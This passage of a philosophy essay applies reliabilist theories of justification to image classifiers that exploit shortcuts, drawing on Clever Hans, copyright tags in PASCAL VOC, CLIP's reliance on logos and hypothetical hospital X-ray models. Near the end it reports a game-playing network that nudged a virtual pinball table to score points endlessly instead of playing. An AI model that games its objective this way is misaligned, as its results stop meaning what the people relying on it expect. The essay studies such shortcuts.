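Buijsman restricts the range to plausible changes, so a face may have a different nose but not a third eye. Films without markers are common, so the marker model seems unreliable by this standard. But he also discusses young birds that recognise their parents by a red spot on the beak. He would vary the shape of the beak and the light, but not the colour of the spot, because the birds' process uses red. By the same reasoning, we should never remove the marker, because the marker model uses it.

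He also remarks that a green spot is not a plausible change. The two reasons lead to the same range for the birds but to opposite verdicts for the marker model. Plausibility is the better reason, because if we always hold fixed whatever a process uses, we exclude the cases that would reveal its shortcuts. But relying on plausibility again raises the question of whose expectations determine what is plausible.

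Distance between inputs also fails to separate the two hospitals. A film with the marker from hospital B can look like one from hospital A, and Buijsman deliberately leaves where people use the program out of the measure. If we count all 920 films with the marker, the marker model is right about 535 of them, or 58%, and the doctors at both hospitals get the same verdict. The same problem arises with barns. From the road, a good front and a real barn look almost identical, so fronts are close to what Athena sees wherever she is, and her rate depends on how many of them we count. Buijsman says that she loses her justification only if the area with the fake fronts is large and varied enough to fill the range. That answer depends on how common the fronts are, which we can't determine from distance alone.

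*Reliabilism and Defeat* (2025), like Buijsman, appeals to similarity. It formulates reliabilism in general as the view that a belief's justification depends on whether similar beliefs are, or would be, true. It recommends a flexible notion of similarity so that reliabilism can explain how new evidence can take away a person's justification. If someone tells the doctor that the program often fails at her hospital, for example, we could compare her belief with others that people hold in spite of such warnings. But this flexibility makes it harder to say, before looking at the verdict, whether a film without the marker is similar to one with it.

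### Whether a trained shortcut succeeds by accident

On the account Buijsman suggests, the marker model also meets the requirement that success be no accident, at least at hospital A. He leaves a full account of this requirement to later work, but he suggests that a process is non-accidentally reliable on the inputs to which natural selection, learning or training on data has calibrated it. He reasons this way about the faces of lighter-skinned men. Training on hospital A's earlier films kept the rule about the marker because the rule worked. Later films from the hospital have the same link between marker and disease, so the model's success on them has the same explanation.

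Fortuna's rule came from one yellow barn. Suppose she stays in the area for a year, checks her guesses up close at hundreds of buildings, and keeps the rule because it is always right. The rule now persists because it is reliable, as Graham requires, but someone who thought her unjustified on the first day may well still think her unjustified. The marker model is in the same position as Fortuna after her year of checking.

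Graham's account distinguishes the two models at hospital B. His normal conditions are the ones that explained a process's success when it acquired its function. For the lung model, the condition is that pneumonia changes how lungs look, which is also true at hospital B. For the marker model, it is that most films with the marker come from sick patients. At hospital B only 60 of the 420 films with the marker do, so the model's 60 correct "pneumonia" outputs there are accidents. However, Graham's lowest grade of warrant requires only that a process work as it did when it acquired its function, so a belief can have this grade outside normal conditions. If we extend his account from perception to programs, a doctor at hospital B who believes the marker model's output still has warrant of that grade, but not of the next one, which requires normal conditions.

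An account of what counts as accidental would have to consider more than the program's origin to exclude the marker model at hospital A. Training explains why the program responds to the marker, but not why the marker is correlated with pneumonia, which may be a coincidence. We could therefore require that something maintain the link between the cue and the answer. The marker model fails this test if nobody can say why hospital A's films show the link. If the hospital sends its most feverish patients to the only machine that prints markers, the model passes as long as this practice continues.

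A chest drain also passes, since a collapsed lung leads doctors to insert one. A stricter account could require the condition to produce the cue without the involvement of doctors or hospital routines. That would exclude both drains and markers, but also much ordinary evidence. A patient's age and recent contact with infected people are not effects of pneumonia, but a doctor is right to consider them.

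The milder requirement is therefore more promising, but it needs a limit. Hospital A's practice with feverish patients would end if the hospital bought a second machine that prints markers, and no link between a cue and a disease would survive every possible change. An account of accident has to specify which changes the link must survive, and for how long. The marker model at hospital A fails if the link must survive a move to another hospital, but passes if it must survive only until next week.

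## Letting purpose or context choose, or reporting several figures

The marker model doesn't determine how long the link between marker and disease has to last, and the other rules also left questions that we couldn't answer by looking at the process. Perhaps the answer depends instead on who is assessing the belief, or on what the program is for. Or perhaps we don't need a single answer and can report several rates.

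### The speaker's context

In 1995, the philosopher Mark Heller argued that it is unreasonable to demand a general principle for choosing the type. *Reliabilism and Relativism* (2015) retells his example of a car that starts almost every time its owner turns the key. This morning's start belongs to many types, such as starting in normal conditions and starting in the morning. We can distinguish this car from one that often fails to start without a principle for choosing among those types.

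Heller held that what phrases such as "the process" refer to depends on context. If someone says that the cat is on the mat, the conversation determines which cat she means. Heller thought it likewise determines which type of process we mean by "the process that led to Smith's belief".

Conee and Feldman agree that context affects how high the standard for "reliable" is. A radiologist might call a program that is right 95% of the time reliable enough for deciding which films to read first, but not for deciding whom to operate on. But this changes only the standard the figure has to meet, whereas the generality problem is about which figure to use.

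They also accept that context sometimes picks out a type. Jones says he has three ways to start his old car: rolling it downhill and putting it in gear, jump-starting it, and praying before he turns the key. Only the first two usually work. If he jump-starts the car and calls the process reliable, we know which type he means because he has just listed the candidates.

People rarely list candidate processes when they say that somebody knows something. If Jones remarks that Smith knows there is a maple nearby, he has not mentioned any process and may not have one in mind. Conee and Feldman see no reason to think that the truth of his remark depends on what he has in mind. He may also have the wrong process in mind. Suppose he sees Smith identify a bird after a brief glimpse in poor light and says that she doesn't know what it is. If she actually recognised its song, she does know, by a different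 type of process from the one he is thinking of.

*Reliabilism and Relativism* raises a similar objection. In another of Heller's examples, Ravonda looks through a window and believes that a postal worker is outside her door. If the people discussing her wrongly think that the viewing conditions are abnormal, their conversation will pick out a type that doesn't apply to her. The paper repairs the view by making the relevant type the one that best explains the belief, given the evaluators' purposes. The evaluators can be wrong about which type that is.

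The paper illustrates this with a driver who loses patience in heavy traffic and crashes at a roundabout where many others have crashed. For a jury deciding who was responsible, the best explanation is the driver's impatience, even if nobody mentioned it in court, but for someone trying to improve the city's transport, it is the traffic.

### A radiologist and an auditor

Suppose a doctor at hospital A believes a patient has pneumonia because the marker model output "pneumonia". A radiologist there has to decide whether to start treatment based on the doctor's belief. An auditor at hospital B, which is considering buying the model, examines the same belief as a sample of what the model does.

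The radiologist explains the belief by saying that the program flagged the film. He counts films taken at his own hospital and gets a reliability of 95%. The auditor wants to know how the program works, so for him the best explanation is that it found a marker. He counts films from hospital B and gets 60%. If justification requires 90%, the radiologist calls the belief justified and the auditor calls it unjustified. If context settles both the type of process and the range of films, both are right.

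On this view they don't contradict each other, any more than two people do when one says "I am tired" and the other says "I am not". Yet if they spoke on the telephone, they would surely think that they disagreed. I expect the auditor would back down about the doctor's belief once he remembered that the film came from hospital A, and would say instead that the program is not good enough for hospital B. His purpose gave him a reason to ask about the beliefs his own colleagues would form, which is a different question from whether this doctor's belief is justified.

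The repaired view also gives the auditor a type of process without the range of cases over which to measure its success rate. On the best explanation, the program checks for a marker, but, as we saw with Lyons's rule, naming the algorithm does not fix its success rate. The auditor took his figure from hospital B because he works there. The roundabout example doesn't raise this problem, because we can name the cause of a crash without giving it a success rate.

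*Reliabilism and Relativism* denies that any formula will always take us from a context to the best explanation. That may be true of explanations in general, but it is a weakness in an answer to the generality problem. The program's maker also has purposes, and would prefer a type with a rate of 95%. Without a rule that says whose purposes count and what follows from them, we are close to Conee and Feldman's horse race example, in which the speaker decides what made a horse suitable after seeing which one won.

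Letting the believer's own purposes select the type or the range does not help either, and the dissertation *Reliabilism and the Generality Problem* (2016) criticises attempts to do this. Suppose that two doctors at hospital A read the same output at the same desk, and one also advises hospital B. If their interests made the selection, one doctor could be justified and the other not, although they formed the same belief in the same way. A survey by Beddor (2026) in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* discusses replies to the generality problem based on common sense, cognitive science and the causes of belief, but none based on context.

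### The use that a maker declares

Purposes are easier to identify when someone has to write them down, as makers of regulated products do. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider states this purpose in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

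For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, many other duties depend on this statement. Once these take effect, providers will have to test their systems against measures and thresholds that suit the intended purpose. Their data must be sufficiently representative for that purpose and take account of the setting in which people will use the system. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Providers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour.

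The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bases a medical device's intended use on the objective intent of the people legally responsible for its labelling. It judges that intent from the labelling and other evidence, such as advertising. A device's indications for use also name the condition and patients it is meant for. In January 2025 draft guidance on devices that use AI, the FDA recommended testing on data that represent the intended population and reporting results for subgroups.

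Suppose the marker model's maker says the model is for detecting pneumonia on films from hospital A. The figure for the intended use is then 95%. If the maker instead says it is for hospitals in general, films from hospital A alone don't represent the intended use, and the maker needs films from places like hospital B.

The two systems differ when hospital B buys a program that its maker intended only for hospital A. Under an FDA rule amended in 2021, the agency does not treat a maker as intending a new use for an authorised device solely because the maker knows that doctors use it that way. Hospital B's films would therefore stay outside the intended use. In Europe they would also stay outside the intended purpose, but the provider would have to consider running the program on them as reasonably foreseeable misuse. The word "reasonably" would make this standard circular for a reliabilist,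 as it did for plausible inputs.

A reliabilist could avoid that difficulty by counting only the declared use. This rule is principled, since anyone can read the declaration, and it contains no words of approval, so it meets two of Conee and Feldman's three conditions. The remaining condition, that the verdicts be defensible, is open to Buijsman's objection that designers can intend too much or too little.

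Declared uses can be too narrow or too broad. Suppose the lung model's maker names only hospital A. A doctor at hospital B who relies on the lung model's output is right 90% of the time, as her colleague at hospital A is, but her films fall outside the declared class. The rule then either doesn't apply to her belief or counts it as unjustified because of a sentence in a manual. Now suppose the marker model's maker names every hospital in the country, most of them like B. The rule then counts the belief of a doctor at hospital A as unjustified, as it did when we weighted hospitals by how common they are.

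The maker can also change the declaration. Suppose the marker model's instructions name both hospitals, so that its rate over their 2,000 films is 77.5%. After the audit, the maker removes hospital B, and the rate for the intended use rises to 95%. A regulator should welcome this change, because it warns hospital B and loses the maker a sale. But it would be odd if the edit also justified beliefs that doctors at hospital A had been forming in the same way all along.

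A declaration can still improve people's beliefs by changing how they form them. If doctors read the new instructions, trust the program only on hospital A's films and check all others themselves, their habit is more reliable than trusting the program everywhere. Their beliefs are better justified because their habit has changed, and merely stipulating a class would not have this effect.

### Computational reliabilism

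Scientists often rely on programs whose workings nobody can follow step by step. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism to explain how beliefs based on computer simulations can still be justified. Durán (2025) extends the account to machine learning in *Beyond transparency*. On his view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its outputs are true most of the time.

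Durán follows Alston in treating reliability as a propensity, so a good track record is only evidence of it. Other evidence comes from what he calls reliability indicators. Some are technical, such as error rates, validation against observed data and tolerance of a change of domain. Others concern the program's place in science, such as whether it incorporates accepted concepts and expert knowledge. The rest are social, such as debate among researchers and attempts to replicate results. No indicator is enough alone, and how much each one counts depends on the context, goals and values involved.

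His main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs and reported an AUC of 0.954. To check that the network had not just fitted accidents of the sample, they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. This check could not have exposed a shortcut, because randomly labeling hospital A's films would also stop the marker from predicting the label, and a network trained on them would do no better than chance. Durán argues that the AUC gives no justification for believing that someone is a criminal, because the network's categories have no connection with what researchers know about crime.

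The same reasoning counts against the marker model even at hospital A, where its accuracy is highest, because there is no medical reason for a mark in the corner to indicate pneumonia. So the indicators can detect a weakness that the test score doesn't show. Durán also discusses a network by Rich Caruana and colleagues that predicted the risk from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which was statistically accurate given how hospitals were treating them. But physicians had assumed that the predictions referred to a shared baseline of care, when care differed with patients' medical background. Using the predictions to decide who needed treatment could therefore have been dangerous.

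Computational reliabilism does not specify which type or range to use, however. It attaches reliability to the algorithm, so the type is roughly "believing this algorithm's output", and Durán adopts Alston's phrase "an appropriate range of cases" without saying which range is appropriate. He describes Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments, as a success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be only locally reliable. That conclusion requires first dividing the cases by country, and the account provides no rule for whether to divide them further by hospital.

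Durán's account also depends on purpose, because he counts an output as true if it is adequate for the purposes at hand. His account is therefore best read as a guide to the evidence for a claim of reliability, once someone has specified the claim. He says he has not settled how to rank and weigh the indicators.

Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises problems about how warrant is transmitted, whether an artifact's internal features are indispensable to its reliability, and opacity connected with errors. The marker model shows why the first two matter. Its developers may have curated their data and validated the model carefully, but that doesn't make its outputs at hospital B any more accurate. Durán also wants a justification that doesn't depend on revealing how the algorithm works, yet to object that markers have no medical meaning, we must know that the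 model uses them. An outsider could find this out by painting markers in and out of films and watching the output. The problem is therefore not fatal, but it makes the line between external and internal evidence less sharp.

Paul Humphreys objected that egregious errors should make us withdraw a claim of reliability, however rare they are. Two programs can each be right about 950 of hospital A's films, one with 50 false alarms and the other with 50 missed cases of pneumonia. Their accuracy is the same, but a hospital would not regard them as equally dependable. Defenders of computational reliabilism have answered Humphreys by adding conditions meant to prevent egregious errors. A reliabilist could also report separate figures for false alarms and missed cases.

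### A vector of reliabilities

Wunderlich (2003), in *Vector reliability*, argues that looking for a single number was a mistake. He associates each belief with a vector, a structured collection of reliability figures, and leaves it to a criterion of justification to say which vectors are good enough. We can write a short one for each of our models:

| Films counted | Marker model | Lung model |
|---|---|---|
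| Hospital A | 95% | 90% |
| Hospital B | 60% | 90% |
| Marker independent of the disease, half the patients ill | 50% | 90% |

Wunderlich draws on two problems in ethics. One is how to choose between streams of benefit that never end. If one policy yields one unit of benefit a year for ever and another yields two, both totals are infinite, so they don't show which policy is better, but the second is better every year. The other problem is how to rank social arrangements without combining everyone's welfare into one total. We can still prefer one arrangement if everyone is better off under it.

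The comparison with endless streams is apt because a process belongs to infinitely many types. Suppose infinitely many of them have a rate of 95% and infinitely many have a rate of 60%. If we alternate between the two kinds, the average tends to 77.5%. If we list two of the first kind for each one of the second, it tends to about 83%. Both lists contain the same types, so no average is correct unless something fixes the order.

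We can still compare vectors entry by entry. A program that scored 85% on all three groups of films would be worse than the lung model on each, so beliefs based on the lung model would be better justified however we weighted the groups. The marker and lung models can't be ranked this way, because each is better on at least one group. That may be the right result for a doctor at hospital A, where the marker model is right more often but many people would feel uneasy relying on it.

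We can also reach a verdict from a vector alone when all its entries fall on the same side of the standard. The lung model's entries are equal, so whatever the standard is, the model either passes on all three groups or fails on all three. The marker model passes on all three only if the standard is 50% or lower, and fails on all three only if the standard is above 95%. For any standard in between, including 90%, the verdict depends on which entry we use.

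We could count a belief as justified only if every entry meets the standard, or if at least one does. Both rules fail if we put every type into the vector. If a true belief is based on the lung model at hospital A, one of its types consists of this token and the 100 tokens in which the model was wrong. The rate for that type is 1 in 101, or about 1%, so under the strict rule even this belief is unjustified. If a false belief is based on the same model, one of its types consists of this token and the 900 in which the model was right. The rate for that type is 99.9%, so under the lenient rule the false belief is justified, and so is every other belief based on the model.

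The vector therefore has to leave out such artificial types, and a rule for doing so must solve part of the generality problem. Wunderlich says that his approach moves most of the work from choosing a number to constructing a criterion. This helps when the entries agree, because we can then reach a verdict without choosing among them. When they disagree, the verdict depends on the criterion, as it previously depended on the choice of type.

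### Reliability under several types at once

A more recent view, multi-type evidential reliabilism, limits the list by starting from Comesaña's rule. The narrowest type is holding this belief on this evidence, and the others are progressively broader, covering similar beliefs held on similar evidence. A belief is knowledge only if the process is reliable under several of these types. The view is about knowledge, but a reliabilist about justification could adopt the same structure.

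The reason for requiring more than one type to be reliable is the case of a person who is very good at recognising one shade of red and terrible at every other shade. When she judges that something is that shade of red, the narrowest type is reliable. But her judgements of shade in general are unreliable, and she seems lucky that the object was the one shade she can recognise.

Applied to the doctors at hospital B, the view gives sensible results. We can count their films and use two types, believing this output of the program and believing whatever the program outputs:

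| Belief at hospital B | This output | Any output |
|---|---|---|
| "Pneumonia", marker model | 14% | 60% |
| "No pneumonia", marker model | 93% | 60% |
| "Pneumonia", lung model | 50% | 90% |
| "No pneumonia", lung model | 99% | 90% |

With a standard of 90%, only the last belief passes under both types. Comesaña's rule alone would also pass the marker model's "no pneumonia" outputs, which are right 93% of the time mainly because few patients at hospital B are ill. Requiring a second type excludes them. The doctor also reads accurate laboratory results on the same screen, but these cannot make her belief in the marker model pass, because a high rate under a broad type cannot make up for a low rate under a narrow one.

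At hospital A, however, the marker model scores 95% under both types and passes. The doctor's evidence is a word on a screen, so no type in the series mentions the marker. The model fails only if we also count films from hospital B, which lower its rate to 58% for the "pneumonia" output and 77.5% for all outputs.

Defenders of the view accept that the surroundings matter in this way. A man who misjudges only shades of violet can still know that something is orange if violet things are rare where he lives. On a planet where 80% of things are violet, his judgements of shade are right only about 20% of the time, so he no longer knows that the thing is orange. Adding types does not settle whether hospital B's films should affect a belief at hospital A in the same way, because that is a question about the range.

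The view also needs a limit on the series of broader types. If the series extends to every program the hospital uses, and most of the others are bad, beliefs based on the lung model fail as well. The limit depends on how similar two beliefs and their evidence have to be, and one suggestion is that context determines this. A radiologist and an auditor could then set different limits.

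## Deciding what a Clever Hans case shows

The marker model has a different rate for each reference class, and each rate is correct for the films in that class. So perhaps a classifier that relies on a shortcut has no special defect, and the only mistake is to quote a rate without naming the cases it covers. We can test this idea on Clever Hans, the horse these cases are named after, because his investigator measured his success on two classes of question.

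### The horse

Hans belonged to a Mr von Osten, who was convinced he had taught the horse to read, count and do arithmetic. Hans answered most questions by tapping a hoof. In *Clever Hans (the horse of Mr. Von Osten)* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst compared tests in which the questioner knew the answer with tests in which nobody present did. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. They then repeated the problem after finding out the answer. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of test so that fatigue could not explain the failures.

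| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Nobody knew the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 tests | 8% of 49 tests |
| Finding a written word among several | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

The columns give one animal's success rates in two reference classes. Pooling the number-card tests gives a rate of about 49%, but that figure would have been different if Pfungst had run more tests of either kind.

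To find the cue, Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner, and in only two of the 35 in which he certainly could not. Pfungst then noticed that questioners bent forward slightly after asking a question and jerked their heads up a little when Hans reached the right number of taps. Hans started tapping at the forward movement and stopped at the upward one. The questioners made these movements involuntarily, and onlookers who didn't know to look for them never noticed them.

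### A tag on the pictures of horses

A century later, researchers found a similar cue in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that was then a standard test for image classifiers. In *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), Bach, Montavon and colleagues used the collection to compare a neural network with a classifier based on Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises the small patches of a picture in a long list of numbers. They scored both by average precision, which is 100% if a classifier ranks every picture with a horse above every picture without one. The Fisher classifier scored 80.45% on horses and the network 81.60%.

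The researchers then used a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation to see which parts of a picture each classifier relied on. It takes the classifier's output f(x) for a picture x and works backwards through the calculation, giving each pixel p a share R_p of the output, so that

Σₚ R_p = f(x).

Colouring the pixels by their shares produces a heatmap. For one picture, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse, while the Fisher classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had such a tag, and researchers had used the collection for years without noticing.

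Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, confirmed the finding by editing pictures. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car changed the Fisher classifier's output from "car" to "horse".

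The researchers sorted the classifier's heatmaps by computer and found that, besides the tag, it sometimes responded to a horse and rider, and sometimes to hurdles and other features of show jumping. The sorting also showed that the network used strips of plain blue at the edges of aeroplane pictures as a cue. The developers had created these strips by repeating the border pixels of pictures that were not square, because the network needed square inputs.

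### Models trained without labels

Both of these classifiers learned from labelled pictures. In unsupervised learning, a model learns from unlabelled data, and developers often build many different classifiers on top of a single model. They also use unsupervised learning for anomaly detection, in which a program learns what normal items look like and flags unusual ones. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reports that every detector it examined relied on the wrong features in at least some cases.

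Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues found such effects in several widely used models (*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, 2024; published in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, 2025). In one experiment, they built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a model pre-trained on medical images. They combined films from the NIH with films from a public COVID-19 repository, much as DeGrave and colleagues had done. Averaged over films with and without the disease, the classifier was right 88.6% of the time. It was right about every NIH film, but it gave false alarms on 40% of the repository's films without COVID-19. The published figures imply a false alarm rate of about 13% over both sources. PubMedCLIP had treated films as similar partly because they carried similar written annotations.

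Other experiments measured how a model did after the researchers changed the pictures so that a cue no longer helped:

| Model and task | Ordinary test | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, telling kinds of truck apart | 85.0% correct | 80.5% with a logo on every picture |
| SimCLR, telling kinds of fish apart | 82.2% correct | 78.6% on pictures that all include people |
| Barlow Twins, telling kinds of fish apart | 83.1% correct | 75.6% on pictures that all include people |
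| D2Neighbors, finding factory defects | 4% of defects missed | 26% missed with smoother image resizing |

The cues a model used depended on how it was trained. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins used the trucks themselves. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these effects come more from the learning methods than from the data.

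### The deflationary thesis

According to the deflationary thesis, a Clever Hans system is reliable where its cue holds and unreliable elsewhere, and the only mistake was not specifying which class of cases its success rate covered. Hans was right about 98% of the number cards when the questioner knew the answer and 8% when nobody did, so on this view we can't say whether he was reliable without specifying a class of cases.

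Much of what happened in these cases fits the thesis. Finding the copyright tag did not change the Fisher classifier's score on horses in that collection, which is still 80.45%. Researchers learned only that they should not expect the same score on other horse pictures. Similarly, the multimodal models that answered questions about missing X-rays do well on the benchmark's questions, but a doctor with a new patient has a different kind of question.

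We can test the thesis by correcting the fault it identifies. Suppose the marker model's maker states that the output is correct for 95% of X-rays taken with hospital A's current machines and mix of patients. Nobody who reads this will expect 95% accuracy at hospital B. If the thesis is right, we should have no further objection to a doctor at hospital A believing the output.

### Not knowing where the cue holds

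One objection is that the doctor doesn't know the rate depends on the marker, so she won't notice if the link between marker and disease breaks. Similarly, a spectator who can't add might believe whatever number Hans taps. As long as the questioner knows the answers, the spectator is right more than nine times in ten, and a reliabilist should call her beliefs justified. This isn't absurd, because she is in effect learning the answers from the questioner, through his head movements and the horse. But she would still believe Hans when nobody knew the answer. If questioners knew half the answers, and Hans did as well as he did on the number cards, she would be right only 53% of the time.

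On Goldman's theory, the spectator's ignorance doesn't by itself make her beliefs unjustified. But it does give her a broader habit of trusting Hans than that of someone who knows about the head movements and would trust him only when the questioner knew the answer. The deflationary thesis can accommodate this difference because the two habits have different success rates.

Naming the right class is harder than the thesis suggests, however. Von Osten had a class in mind. He believed that when he asked a question silently, Hans could hear the faint sounds of his inner speech, and that Hans would fail if these sounds were blocked. In 20 tests with the sounds supposedly blocked, Hans was wrong 95% of the time. In 28 tests with the sounds supposedly unblocked, he was always right. These rates are as far apart as Pfungst's. But when Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans gave some right answers with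 the sounds blocked, and he did equally well when Pfungst did not ask the question inwardly. Pfungst attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. Presumably von Osten moved his head differently when he expected Hans to fail.

So von Osten had named a class and supported it with statistics, but the class was wrong because he was mistaken about the cue. Even "the questioner knows the answer" is not quite accurate. Hans gave the right day of the week for four dates out of 14 although the questioner didn't know the answers, but the horse's keeper was present and knew those four. Someone had to discover what Hans was responding to before anyone could say where he was reliable.

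### Predicting failures in advance

A rate covers only the class of cases that someone measured, but knowing the cue lets us predict failures in classes that nobody has tested. From the heatmap, but not from the Fisher classifier's score for horses, we could predict that adding a tag would make it label a sports car as a horse.

The factory-defect case is similar. D2Neighbors compares a picture of a product with pictures of defect-free products and flags it if it differs too much. The smoother resizing improved the pictures, so a manufacturer who defined the class as "pictures at least as good as the test pictures" would have included them. But the researchers' analysis had shown that the detector relied partly on very fine detail, which smoothing removes. Someone who knew this could have predicted that the detector would miss more defects.

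A defender of the thesis can reply that a prediction about tagged cars is just a prediction of the success rate in one more class. On this view, the statement that a classifier relies on the tag summarises its success rates over many classes, including some that nobody has measured. Alston's account, which treats reliability as a disposition, allows such a summary. The reply seems right, but a published list of measured rates would still not replace knowledge of the cue, because it would leave out the classes that nobody had thought to measure.

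Knowing which cue a system uses doesn't tell us how often it will fail. Putting a logo on every picture lowered CLIP's score by only 4.5 percentage points. Lapuschkin and colleagues expect that the Fisher classifier will probably not detect horses in real-world data, but this goes beyond their evidence. About four in five horse pictures in the collection had no tag, and the classifier must have ranked many of them highly to score 80%. It may well do worse on horses in fields, away from hurdles, but they don't give a rate for such pictures.

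Heatmaps can also mislead. Grote and colleagues point out that leading techniques for explaining a model's output are sometimes wrong and sometimes give conflicting results. The edited pictures of horses and cars are therefore better evidence than the heatmaps alone.

### Two systems with the same record

The thesis faces a more difficult case when two systems do equally well in the named class but only one relies on a cue. Underspecification makes such pairs easy to produce. The two horse classifiers were nearly such a pair, with scores about one point apart.

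Suppose that hospital C has 500 films with pneumonia and 500 without, and that the marker appears on 450 of the films with pneumonia and 50 of the others. The marker model and the lung model are then each right about 900 films, with 50 false alarms and 50 missed cases. On hospital C's films alone, the two models are equal on every success rate we have considered. Many people would still rather rely on the lung model. If they are right to, then which model we should rely on depends on more than success rates within a named class.

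Vandenburgh would say that the difference concerns knowledge. As with his COVID-19 network, a doctor who relies on the marker model may have a justified belief without knowing that it is true. He bases this on a condition called safety, which requires that the belief could not easily have been false, meaning that it is also true in similar possible situations in which she holds it. Suppose someone reads 8:14 from a stopped clock and it happens to be 8:14. Her belief is true but unsafe, since a minute later she would have formed the same belief and been wrong. Similarly, a classifier that recognises gulls by the water behind them may be right nearly every time, but it still outputs "gull" if we replace the gull with a warbler and keep the water.

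On this account, using an irrelevant feature is not always a fault. Vandenburgh describes a program that has to tell whether x is 0 or 1 when it also receives an irrelevant y, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and outputs 1 if z is above 0.5. When x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3, and when x is 0, z is 0. The program is therefore always right, although a heatmap could reasonably highlight y. A cue makes a belief unsafe only if relying on it could easily have led to a false belief.

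Whether safety distinguishes the models at hospital C depends on which situations count as similar. Vandenburgh suggests counting a possibility if its probability, given the program's output, is high enough. Of each model's 500 "pneumonia" outputs, 50 are false, so the probability that the patient is healthy given that output is 10% for both. On this test, if one model's outputs are safe, so are the other's.

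We could instead imagine that the patient was healthy and leave the rest of the film as it was. With the marker still there, the marker model would still output "pneumonia", which would now be false. The lung model's output would usually change, because his lungs would look clear. This distinguishes the models only if we may hold the marker fixed. If hospital C sends feverish patients to the one machine that prints markers, a healthy patient might have gone to another machine and had a film without one. Vandenburgh sees the same problem with gulls and water, since where an animal lives affects what is behind it in a photograph. He suggests that we may be able to treat the animal and its background as independent because we can change either one separately.

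Films that show the marker without the disease are a class of plausible inputs, much like the doubled films on which the marker model scored 50%. Vandenburgh's reply therefore still requires choosing a class, but to assess knowledge rather than justification. It lets a reliabilist say that the doctor's belief is justified but lacks something that knowledge requires.

A simpler reply is that the lung model is more reliable over a wider class. The models tie at hospital C, but the lung model does much better at hospital B. If this is why people prefer the lung model, their preference doesn't refute the thesis, because it is based on reliability over a different class from the one the maker named.

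### Agreement on every input

To see whether anything else could explain the preference, we can imagine two systems that agree over wider and wider classes. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, do this in stages, first supposing that a misleading cue, such as how patients are positioned for an X-ray, matches the disease in every population that anyone can test. A model that responds to positioning and a model that responds to the disease then give identical outputs on all the available films, so no test on those films can tell the models apart, however many hospitals supply the films.

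A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would settle the matter, but by assumption no such patient turns up. Researchers would have to edit a film or find a ward where staff position everyone the same way. To do either, they must already know something about how positioning and disease are related, which they can't learn from the models' test results.

Oh and Jin then suppose that two models agree with the truth on every input. The models may still reach their outputs by different steps, and the internal structure of only one might match the real process that links the disease to the film. Both are perfectly reliable, and an explanation of either could faithfully describe how that model works, but a scientist can't tell from this which model has the matching structure. If she happens to have that model and concludes that the disease works as the model does, her conclusion is true by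 luck, and Oh and Jin deny that it is knowledge.

Their argument doesn't refute the deflationary thesis about the doctor's beliefs. They accept that a person may be justified in believing a reliable model's prediction without a further explanation of why it is right. If the marker model were right about every plausible film, it would be hard to say what was wrong with believing its outputs.

The argument does apply to beliefs about what a system can do. A spectator who sees Hans tap seven times for seven balls may come to believe that there are seven balls, and that belief is reliably formed as long as the questioner knows the answer. Von Osten also believed, falsely, that Hans could count. A perfect record on questions whose answers the questioner knew could not have supported that belief, because Hans would have had the same record whether he counted or watched the questioner.

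The same goes for "this program recognises pneumonia". A defender of the thesis can point out that inferring an ability from a good record is itself a way of forming beliefs, with its own success rate. To measure that rate, we would have to choose a class of systems and find out how each one works. If the systems in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* are typical, the rate may be low, at least for the belief that a system always uses the right features. The thesis therefore accounts well for beliefs about individual patients, but naming the class does not remove this further mistake about the program.

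### Spurious for which purpose

One could also reply that whether a cue is spurious depends on what the system is for. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, describes Clever Hans behaviour as the use of unintended cues to solve a task. If so, we can't call a system a Clever Hans without knowing what somebody intended. If a showman had wanted a horse that stopped tapping at a tiny nod, the nod would have been the intended cue.

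Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a neural network that learned to play a pinball video game by nudging the virtual table so that the ball kept passing over a switch that scored points. It could do this indefinitely and never used the flippers. The researchers call this rational if the aim is to score points in that game. On a real table, such strong nudges would trigger the mechanism that stops play, so the strategy is a shortcut if the aim is to learn pinball.

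CLIP is an even clearer case, because people use the same model for different purposes. Its developers trained it to match pictures with their captions, and text and faces in a picture help with that task. When someone uses CLIP to tell kinds of truck apart, the writing on a truck becomes a misleading cue, although the model has not changed.

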